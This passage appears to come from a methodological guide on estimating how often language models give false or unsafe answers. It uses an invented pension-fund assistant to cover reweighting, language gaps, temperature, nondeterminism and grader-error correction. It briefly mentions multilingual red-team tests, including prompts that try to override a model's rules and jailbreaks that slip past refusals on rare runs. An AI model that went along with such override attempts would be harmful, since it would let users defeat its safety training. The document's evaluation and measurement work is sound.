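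HIP-LLM also estimates the probability of completing a run of future tasks without a failure. If p is the success rate and the tasks are independent draws from the same profile, the probability of n successes in a row is

R(n) = pⁿ

At the invented fund's English rate of 2.8%, the chance of ten sound responses in a row is about 75% (0.972¹⁰). It falls to about 65% after the shift towards open questions, and is about 43% (0.92¹⁰) for a member who asks only open questions.

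Unlike the weighted sum, this calculation requires the tasks to be independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude long conversations in which one task affects the next, although an analyst can treat a whole conversation as one task that succeeds or fails. The fund would have to do this to estimate the chance that ten conversations are all sound.

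The team tested HIP-LLM on coding and reading benchmarks. In one experiment they varied the balance between two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions for high-school students. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H, against 90% and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From those accuracies, the weighted sum gives these failure rates:

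| Share of RACE-H in the mix | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

The two models look similar under the first mix, but under the second GPT-4o fails almost three times as often. HIP-LLM's full estimates show the same pattern. The 55% is doubtful, because another part of the paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, which would be impossible with that score. The experiment still demonstrates how weights work, but it is poor evidence about GPT-4o.

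A simulation in the same paper gives less support for knowing the exact profile. The researchers set the true success rate at 58.6% and compared estimates that used the correct weights with estimates weighted by dataset size. The correct weights reduced the error of a basic Bayesian estimate from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points in small samples, but raised it slightly in large samples, from 0.5 to 0.7 points. Both sets of weights gave nearly the same answer in this simulation, so it can't show what happens when a benchmark's mix is badly wrong. The reading experiment and the pension example are better evidence for that case.

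### When reweighting fails

The formula needs a rate for every stratum, and sometimes no benchmark supplies one. The invented fund's calculations use a member's salary history and the fund's own rules, so a public test of school mathematics would be little help in estimating how often they go wrong. Leaving the stratum out and rescaling the other weights would amount to assuming that calculations fail as often as the other tasks do on average.

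It is better to treat the missing rate for calculations as a range and compute r at both ends. The document and open questions together contribute 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.08, or 2.3 percentage points. Calculations make up 10% of traffic, so r is between 2.3% and 12.3% whatever their rate is. If the analyst can defend a range of 2% to 15% for calculations, r is between 2.5% and 3.8%. That may be narrow enough to choose a rating, but the range for r would probably be too wide if calculations made up half the traffic.

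A harder problem to notice arises when a benchmark has the right label but the wrong prompts. Suppose that 80% of the fund's open questions concern common facts, with a failure rate of 2%, and 20% concern rare ones, with a failure rate of 32%. The rate for the stratum is

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.08

A benchmark split evenly between common and rare facts would give a rate of 17% for the same assistant, and one with only rare facts would give 32%. Using either figure in the formula with the fund's 20% weight would correct the mix between strata but not the mix within this stratum. Splitting the stratum into common and rare facts would solve this if the analyst could tell the two kinds of question apart in the logs.

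Published recall tests resemble the rare end, since their makers discard questions that most models get right. Such hard prompts are useful for finding failures, but the failure rates they produce don't describe ordinary traffic. The documents can also differ, since a Vectara article may be a technical manual that the model has to condense, while a fund member usually wants one figure from a page of plain rules. Language is another mismatch, because Artificial Analysis describes the suite that includes AA-Omniscience as primarily English.

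Suppose the fund used Gemini 3 Pro and the analyst had no graded responses. Vectara's 13.6% for document questions and the upper limit of 44% for open questions would contribute 0.70 × 0.136 + 0.20 × 0.44, or about 18 percentage points, before including any errors on calculations. This sum uses the fund's weights, but its error rates come from other people's prompts, so there is little reason to expect it to be close to the fund's real rate. The analyst would do better to grade some of the fund's own responses in each stratum. The benchmarks can still help the analyst decide where to look first. They suggest that open questions deserve particular attention, and in the invented example those questions produce 57% of the false answers from 20% of the traffic.

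## How rates differ between languages

The task rates in the pension example describe answers in English, but 15% of the invented fund's traffic is in Spanish. Most published tests also use English, so the analyst has to find out whether an English rate holds in Spanish. The answer may differ for hallucination and harmful output, because a model can refuse harmful requests reliably in a language in which it gets many facts wrong. Hallucination depends on the facts a model has learned and how well it processes questions in that language, while harmful output depends largely on whether its refusal training carries over from English.

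### Hallucination in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages for 11 small open-weight models. To build a grader for all 30 languages, they machine-translated about 30,000 English answers that contained deliberately inserted errors. They then used the translations to train a version of Llama 3 to compare an answer with a Wikipedia article and mark each token as hallucinated or not.

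The detector makes mistakes, and the team corrected for them using two measures. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. For each language, the estimate is

rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75 (invented figures). About 600 of the flagged tokens are real hallucinations. Those 600 are 75% of all the hallucinated tokens, so there are about 800 in all and the rate is 8%.

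GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles, and the team applied this method to the models' answers. Averaged across languages, the models hallucinated between 7% and 12% of their tokens. Rates for individual languages ranged from 5.83% in Sindhi to 16.81% in Hebrew. Sindhi's low rate is surprising because it has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles for a model to learn from. Across all 30 languages, the team found no correlation between the hallucination rate and the amount of text available online.

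Model size mattered more: models with 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated significantly less than those with 3 billion or fewer, although in the Gemma family the larger models hallucinated more. Models that support more languages also hallucinated more, but that correlation is based on only a few model families.

The absolute rates are less certain than the formula suggests. GPT-4 wrote the answers used to measure precision and recall, and inserted errors into them. Precision is usually higher when errors are common, so a test set full of inserted errors probably overstates the detector's precision on ordinary answers, which would make the estimated rates too high.

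Human annotators also marked errors in five of the languages, and using their labels instead of GPT-4's lowered the Russian estimates by about 15%. Sindhi and Hebrew had no human labels. Sindhi's low rate could mean that the models hallucinate less in Sindhi, or that the detector misses natural errors in that language.

### Evidence for a language gap

Other researchers have found that models hallucinate more in languages with less training text. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) found this pattern in biographies that models wrote in 19 languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and found consistently higher rates in the languages with less text, particularly Icelandic, where about 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination.

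Thoresen and Smart count answers and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count tokens, but this difference doesn't seem to explain why their results disagree. Models in the 30-language study wrote longer answers in their strongest languages. Longer answers have more room for error, so counting by answer should have made those languages look worse. The choice of languages is a likelier explanation, because a single difficult language can create a trend among four. Both studies also rely on detectors trained on synthetic errors.

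For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They used 30 core questions and optional local ones, and graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

In the widely quoted result, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The most common was poor sourcing, at 31%, so the 45% isn't a hallucination rate. The closest figure is the fifth of answers with major accuracy problems, which include outdated information. For example, Search Engine Journal reports that several assistants still named Francis as the current pope in late May, after his death in April.

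The EBU describes the problem as systemic and not tied to language. The study supports the claim that the problem occurs in many languages, but not that the rates are equal. According to ARY News' *AI assistants fail at news accuracy, major study reveals*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found significant issues in 53% of the answers it reviewed and accuracy problems in 29%. If it reviewed an average share of the 3,000 answers, or about 136, the margin of error on the 53% would be roughly eight points, so the difference from the overall 45% could be mostly chance. The choice of assistant made a much larger difference, with significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers and 37% or less for each of the others.

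### Unsafe output

Public bodies from eight countries and the European Union, many of them AI safety institutes, jointly tested language models for unsafe output in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The languages ranged from English, French and Japanese to Telugu and Kiswahili, and the prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's rules.

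Human graders found an average of 85.1% of responses acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other; the report doesn't identify which model got which score. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, however, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 points lower. Each language had only one run, so small gaps may not be repeatable.

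A newer benchmark, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), tests 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. Seven models scored lower across all four languages than in English alone, four scored the same and three scored higher. Two of the four that scored the same, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores only because the providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

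The published comparison understates the language gap because the four-language average includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Each language has the same number of prompts, so its average in the other three must be

(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49

The gap is therefore 0.16, not the 0.12 in the published table. This figure still isn't specific to Spanish, and it comes from deliberately risky prompts, not members' ordinary messages.

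Models differ in which language they fail in most often. Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of 16 models for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok, which failed on 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Many GPT configurations did worst in Swahili or Javanese. An operator therefore can't assume that the gap between languages in one model will be the same in another.

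### Disagreement between human and model graders

In the joint test, Vij and colleagues compared a model judge's labels with those of human graders:

| Language | Human and model graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The two kinds of grader disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the response, although Farsi speakers often explain before they decline. The percentages may partly reflect these disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, the two kinds of grader agreed in 97% of cases on whether a response was acceptable.

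Zhang and colleagues found better agreement between human evaluators and the model judge, at 93% to 97% overall, but they checked only 30 responses per language. Agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, which the evaluators read through Google Translate, and lower in Bengali, Chinese and Thai, which native speakers checked. People who read a translation may miss the same things as the model judge, but the sample is too small to be sure.

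Translating responses into English before grading can also change the result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge gave the original response and its English translation the same label in 72.4% to 90.1% of cases, depending on the language and the experiment. For Igbo and Swahili responses, it found more harm in the translations than in the originals. Either the judge had missed harm in the original or the translation had made the response seem more harmful.

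Hallucination graders can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested how well models detect hallucinations in four languages and found them most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi. If the fund's grader caught every false answer in English but only half of those in Spanish, the fund would measure a true Spanish rate of 5.6% as 2.8%, the same as the English rate. The fund needs to check its grader separately in each language before correcting the rates for grading errors.

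### Translated and mixed-language prompts

Researchers often translate one set of English prompts so that every language gets the same test, but the translations can change the questions. Native speakers who checked 945 translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues found problems in 11% of them, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which a model can safely answer.

Even an accurate translation may not resemble what people type. The Farsi prompts in the joint test were in formal Farsi, but native speakers might use informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Similarly, a fund that translated its English test questions into Spanish would miss the regional vocabulary and spelling mistakes in its members' real messages. Local law can also change what a prompt tests. One Cantonese prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement because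 the graders applied Canadian law, under which the poem is out of copyright.

A model can also seem safer in a language because its responses there are nonsense. The grading instructions in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) count incoherent and repetitive responses as safe, which is reasonable when measuring harm. Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in Grok and found that only 2.2% of responses showed a failure to understand, too few to explain why English did worst. The fund should count incoherent and repetitive responses under "does not answer".

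Some conversations mix languages. When researchers prompted the joint test's two models in Cantonese, one replied entirely in English half the time, and the other mixed Cantonese and Mandarin in 42% of its replies. A member of the invented pension fund might write in Spanish and paste in a paragraph from an English letter. The analyst needs a rule that assigns each response to exactly one stratum, or the shares won't add up to 100%. The fund classifies an exchange as Spanish if the member uses any Spanish. If mixed messages were common, they should have their own stratum.

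### The Spanish rate in the pension example

Suppose the fund's assistant gives false information twice as often in Spanish as in English. The gap is invented, though it is smaller than the nearly threefold one between Sindhi and Hebrew. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives

r = 0.85 × 2.8% + 0.15 × 5.6% = 3.2%

| Invented example | Share | Responses a day | Rate | False responses a day |
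|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 17,000 | 2.8% | 476 |
| Spanish | 15% | 3,000 | 5.6% | 168 |
| All | 100% | 20,000 | 3.2% | 644 |

The earlier total of 640 came from the rounded rate. Spanish accounts for 15% of the responses but 26% of the false ones.

In this example, the mix of tasks is the same in both languages, so it can't explain the gap. In real logs it might. If 60% of Spanish questions were open, 30% were document questions and 10% were calculations, the English task rates alone would produce the same result:

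0.30 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 5.6%

The assistant would then be no worse in Spanish, and the remedy would be to improve its answers to open questions. Comparing the two languages within each task would tell these explanations apart.

A pooled sample can easily hide the difference. If the analyst grades 500 responses chosen at random from all traffic, only about 75 will be in Spanish, and about four of those will be false. The margin of error on the Spanish rate would be roughly five percentage points, so the analyst couldn't tell 5.6% from 2.8%. Even if the Spanish rate doubled to 11.2%, the overall rate would rise only from 3.2% to 4.1%.

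In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Llama model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. The difference between English and the other languages combined is unlikely to be chance, but the samples are too small to reveal much about any one language. The highest rate, 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts, comes from six unsafe responses out of 25. A model labelled these responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels.

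The fund can work out how many Spanish responses it needs from the expected rate p and the margin of error d that it can accept. At 95% confidence, and assuming independent responses and a perfect grader, the number is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With p = 0.056 and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 508. A margin of one point raises n to about 2,030. To get 508 Spanish responses by sampling all traffic at random, the analyst would have to grade nearly 3,400 responses, so sampling Spanish separately takes much less grading. Showing that the two languages differ takes more data than estimating the rate in one. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 2.8% and 5.6% at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about 800 responses in each language.

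If the analyst grades 800 of each, pooling them would give an overall rate of 4.2%, because Spanish would make up half the sample. The two rates again have to be weighted by 85% and 15%. Because Spanish has a weight of 15%, an error of two percentage points in its rate changes the overall rate by only 0.3 points. A rough Spanish estimate may therefore be enough for a single occurrence rating, but a separate FMEA row for Spanish-speaking members needs the larger sample.

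## How temperature and nondeterminism affect the rate

The sample sizes for the Spanish estimate assumed that each graded response answers a different prompt. An analyst could also send the same prompt several times. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature. The analyst therefore has to choose a temperature for the test and decide whether to spend the grading budget on new prompts or on repeats.

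### What temperature does to a single prompt

For every token i that could come next, the model computes a raw score z_i, called a logit. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ [sum over all j of exp(z_j ÷ T)]

A low temperature T widens the gaps between the logits, so the top token gains probability at the expense of the others. A high T narrows the gaps, and a very high T makes all tokens almost equally likely. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software uses greedy decoding instead, which means it takes the token with the highest logit.

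In the invented bridge question, suppose that only three tokens can follow "The bridge opened in", with logits of 2.77 for "March", 1.10 for "May" and 0 for "June":

| Invented example | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "March" | 80% | 96.2% | almost 100% |
| Probability of "May" | 15% | 3.4% | almost 0% |
| Probability of "June" | 5% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| Failure rate if March is correct | 20% | 3.8% | almost 0% |
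| Failure rate if May is correct | 85% | 96.6% | almost 100% |

A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, but it makes the model more accurate only if the top token is right.

A test with one question of each kind would have an average failure rate of 52.5% at a temperature of 1, 50.2% at 0.5 and 50% near zero, even though the rate for each question changes a good deal.

### Experiments on temperature and hallucination

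Several experiments have found that temperature has little or no effect on the average hallucination rate. *HalluHard* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of difficult questions described earlier, reports a rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1 for Claude Opus 4.5 without search. The rate for GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, was 77.1% at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Rates within individual subject areas changed by up to five percentage points, but in no consistent direction.

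*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports a much larger test, run for the company Kamiwaza AI. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts and asked 35 open-weight models questions about them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. Some questions were about things the documents never mention, so a model that gave a specific answer instead of declining had fabricated it.

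The lowest fabrication rate came at one of the three temperatures above zero in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. This count doesn't support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. If temperature made no difference and the scores at the four temperatures were equally noisy, one of the three higher settings would have the lowest rate in about 68 of the 90 combinations by chance. The effects were also small. With the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, compared with a 72-point gap between the best and worst models.

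Other studies did find more hallucination at higher temperatures. *HalluDial* (2024), a benchmark for dialogue, reports that the hallucination rate is stable at low temperatures and then rises sharply. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), a small Llama model's descriptions of molecules became less factual as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In *DAHL* (2024), a biomedical benchmark, four small models each did best at a temperature between 0.1 and 0.3, and only slightly worse above that. These results come from small or older models, so they may not hold for a current assistant.

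*Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite trend. When GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, a detector found an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The counts imply that each setting had only about 25 documents, and the researchers are cautious about the trend.

Roig found a clearer disadvantage of temperature zero with long documents, where some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, the model keeps repeating. The pension fund would count these responses under "does not answer", so switching to temperature zero could raise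 the rate in that worksheet row without changing the rate of false information.

Some operators cannot choose the temperature. *HalluHard* notes that the GPT models it tested have no temperature setting, and that Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0.

### Failures that temperature hides or fixes in place

Some false answers recur at almost any temperature. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions and selected the wrong answers to which a model had assigned an average token probability of at least 95%. They then sampled each of those questions ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept producing the same false name. Training the raw models to be assistants had made these confident errors 10 to 35 times as common.

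Confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of each assistant's wrong answers, so most failures may not be this stable. Still, the result shows that consistent answers can be wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes a similar point about industrial uses, where a lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but can't correct outdated or missing knowledge.

A test at temperature zero can miss harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each prompt was to elicit a given behavior and found that many prompts have a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%. These include jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, that the model refuses on most runs. If greedy decoding leads to the refusal, the test will record no failures for a prompt that sometimes fails in use.

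The fund should therefore test at the temperature its assistant uses. Logged responses were already generated at that temperature. An analyst who tests at temperature zero to get repeatable results may find a similar average failure rate, but some of the failures will be on different prompts.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Because of how computers add numbers, the same prompt often produces different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

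Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, so adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The sum depends on the order of the additions, and a model performs a huge number of additions to compute each logit.

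The order of addition can change with the number of users. Serving software groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them together on a graphics processor (GPU). Small programs called kernels divide the arithmetic among the GPU's cores. In a large batch, each core can do complete sums for its own share of the requests. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and then combine the partial results, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

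*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this dependence on batch size as the main cause of the variation. A GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, which the company cites as evidence against the common explanation that cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but users can't control what other people send, so the variation looks random to them.

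The rounding differences are usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, after which the answers could diverge.

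To measure nondeterminism, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not have changed the failure rate.

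The company then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Operators who run their own models can now use this approach without writing kernels, because the serving program SGLang has a deterministic mode based on it, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Turning off dynamic batching would also make outputs repeatable, but *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, notes that this severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. The paper proposes generating text speculatively and then verifying it, partly because special kernels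 slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. The fund doesn't need determinism to estimate its rate, though it would help engineers reproduce a failure.

### How much the measured rate moves

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the logic puzzles. On 100 college mathematics questions, it was right every time on 44, wrong every time on 12, and right in only some runs on the other 44. For those last 44 questions, the elicitation probability of a wrong answer was strictly between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0.

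The models are old, and some of the variation may come from the program that extracted the chosen option from each response. Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers varied more, plausibly because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie. When they ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its answers were identical every time.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The least stable result came from a reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. With numbers in a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 percentage points. With a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, it was zero, but this format needs twice the memory and time.

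A larger set of problems gave a much steadier average. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was 1.04 points, even though over 90% of the examples diverged somewhere in the text. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports similar stability for GPT-5. The model's success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs over 43 requirements, although the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

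These results suggest that nondeterminism at temperature zero is a minor problem for a rate based on thousands of prompts, but it can easily distort a comparison based on 30 prompts.

### Prompt variation and sampling variation

An estimated rate is uncertain for two reasons. The analyst may draw an unusually easy or hard set of prompts, and the model may do better or worse than usual on those prompts. Using more prompts reduces both sources of error, while running each prompt more times reduces only the second.

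Let q be a prompt's elicitation probability, as before. If the analyst draws n prompts at random from real traffic, samples each one k times and averages the results, the variance of the estimated rate is

variance = [Var(q) + E(q(1 − q)) ÷ k] ÷ n

Var(q) measures how much the elicitation probability q differs between prompts. E(q(1 − q)) is the variance of a single response around its prompt's q, averaged over prompts. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. The formula assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes.

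Suppose that 4% of the invented fund's prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest never fail. The mean is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032, the fund's rate of 3.2%. The two parts of the variance are

Var(q) = 0.04 × 0.80² − 0.032² ≈ 0.0246

E(q(1 − q)) = 0.04 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0064

With 3,000 prompts sampled once each, the standard error is √[(0.0246 + 0.0064) ÷ 3,000], or 0.32 percentage points. With 600 prompts sampled five times each, it is √[(0.0246 + 0.0064 ÷ 5) ÷ 600], or 0.66 points. The analyst grades 3,000 responses in both cases, but the standard error is about twice as large with 600 prompts.

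The result depends on how failures are spread over prompts. The last column of this table assumes that every prompt fails 3.2% of the time:

| Invented sampling plan | Responses graded | Standard error if 4% of prompts fail 80% of the time | Standard error if all prompts fail 3.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, once each | 600 | 0.72 points | 0.72 points |
| 600 prompts, five times each | 3,000 | 0.66 points | 0.32 points |
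| 3,000 prompts, once each | 3,000 | 0.32 points | 0.32 points |

For estimating the overall failure rate, running the same prompt again is never more informative than running a new one. The two are equally informative if every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure. If failures are concentrated in a few prompts, repeats add little, and even unlimited repeats of 600 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.64 percentage points.

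In the concentrated case, 3,000 responses from 600 prompts contain about as much information as 720 responses that each came from a different prompt. An analyst who treated all 3,000 as independent would report a standard error of 0.32 points, half the correct figure. Benchmark reports that pool repeated runs can contain the same mistake.

In this example, a lower temperature could raise the fund's rate. If greedy decoding always gave the false answer to the prompts that now fail 80% of the time, the rate would rise from 3.2% to 4%.

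### When repeats are worth buying

The fund can find out how its failures are spread across prompts by sending some prompts twice. The expected share of prompts that give one sound and one false answer is 2 × E(q(1 − q)), where q is a prompt's chance of getting a false answer. Out of 1,000 prompts, that would be about 13 in the concentrated case and about 62 if all prompts were equally risky. The grader has to be consistent, because judging the same answer differently on different days would create false disagreements.

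Sampling a prompt more than once can save money when new prompts are expensive. A pension specialist may need an hour to find the correct answer to an unusual question, but only a minute to grade each further response. In the concentrated case, sampling every prompt twice is better value than sampling more prompts once if preparing a new prompt costs at least eight times as much as generating and grading one more response. The ratio is probably lower for ordinary logged questions, so the fund should grade one response per prompt.

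When the fund compares two system prompts or two model versions on the same questions, a hard question counts against both, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. The variation between runs remains, but running each question several times reduces it.

Repeats are also necessary when the analyst is studying one particular prompt. For example, researchers who extrapolate from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities must first measure those probabilities. Jones and colleagues do this either by sampling a prompt repeatedly or by computing the probability of one specific harmful text. The second method takes much less computation, but it misses outputs that give the same information in different words. Its result may also apply to the wrong temperature, because serving software typically reports token probabilities for a temperature of 1 even if it generated the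 answer at another, as *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out. For the bridge question, an analyst using those probabilities would estimate a failure rate of 20% for a system that runs at 0.5 and fails only 3.8% of the time.

If a member complains about an answer, the fund's engineer learns very little from resending the question once and getting a sound answer. A prompt that fails on 10% of runs will usually pass a single check, and the engineer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the assistant runs at temperature zero, the engineer should spread those runs over busy and quiet hours, because the remaining variation depends on the server's load.

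## Correcting for grader errors and computing an interval

The standard errors above assume that the grader makes no mistakes. The hypothetical pension fund can't pay specialists to check thousands of answers, so its analyst has a language model grade 3,000 logged responses. The grader flags 140 of them, or 4.67%, as containing false information. Some of those flags are wrong, and the grader misses some false answers, so the 4.67% needs correcting before it can be used to estimate the failure rate.

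### Flags and failures

Sensitivity is the share of false answers that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Suppose the fund's grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98. The 3,000 responses then divide roughly like this:

| Invented example | False | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 82 | 58 | 140 |
| Passed | 14 | 2,846 | 2,860 |
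| All | 96 | 2,904 | 3,000 |

The grader is much better at judging sound answers than false ones, but there are 30 times as many sound answers. Its 2% error rate on those adds 58 false alarms, while its 15% error rate on the false answers loses only 14. The rarer the failure, the worse this imbalance gets. For the same grader:

| True failure rate | Flag rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
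|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6% | 9% |
| 3.2% | 4.7% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 99.6% |

The failure rate falls tenfold between the last two rows, but the flag rate hardly changes. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives the example of a model that searches the news for an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing on any given day. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, ten out of eleven of its alerts are false.

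Harmful output is often very rare. OpenAI estimated that an automated labeller would mark 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns as potential harassment violations. If the labeller wrongly marked just 0.05% of acceptable turns, false alarms would account for nearly all of that 0.056%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests, such as medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Flags come from false answers that the grader catches and sound answers that it wrongly flags:

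flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fund, this is

(0.0467 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0267 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.032

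or 3.2%. Lee and colleagues estimate accuracy instead of failure, so what they call sensitivity is the specificity used here. An analyst who copies their formula without swapping the two will get the wrong answer.

The flag rate can overstate or understate the failure rate. With this grader, the two are equal when 11.8% of answers are false, and above that point the flag rate is too low because missed failures outnumber false alarms. The correction can also give a negative estimate. This would happen if the grader had flagged only 1.5% of responses, because with a 2% false-alarm rate it would be expected to flag 2% even for a perfect assistant. The analyst would then report zero and recheck the specificity.

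The 3,000 responses are only a sample, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of the flag rate is

√(0.0467 × 0.9533 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0039

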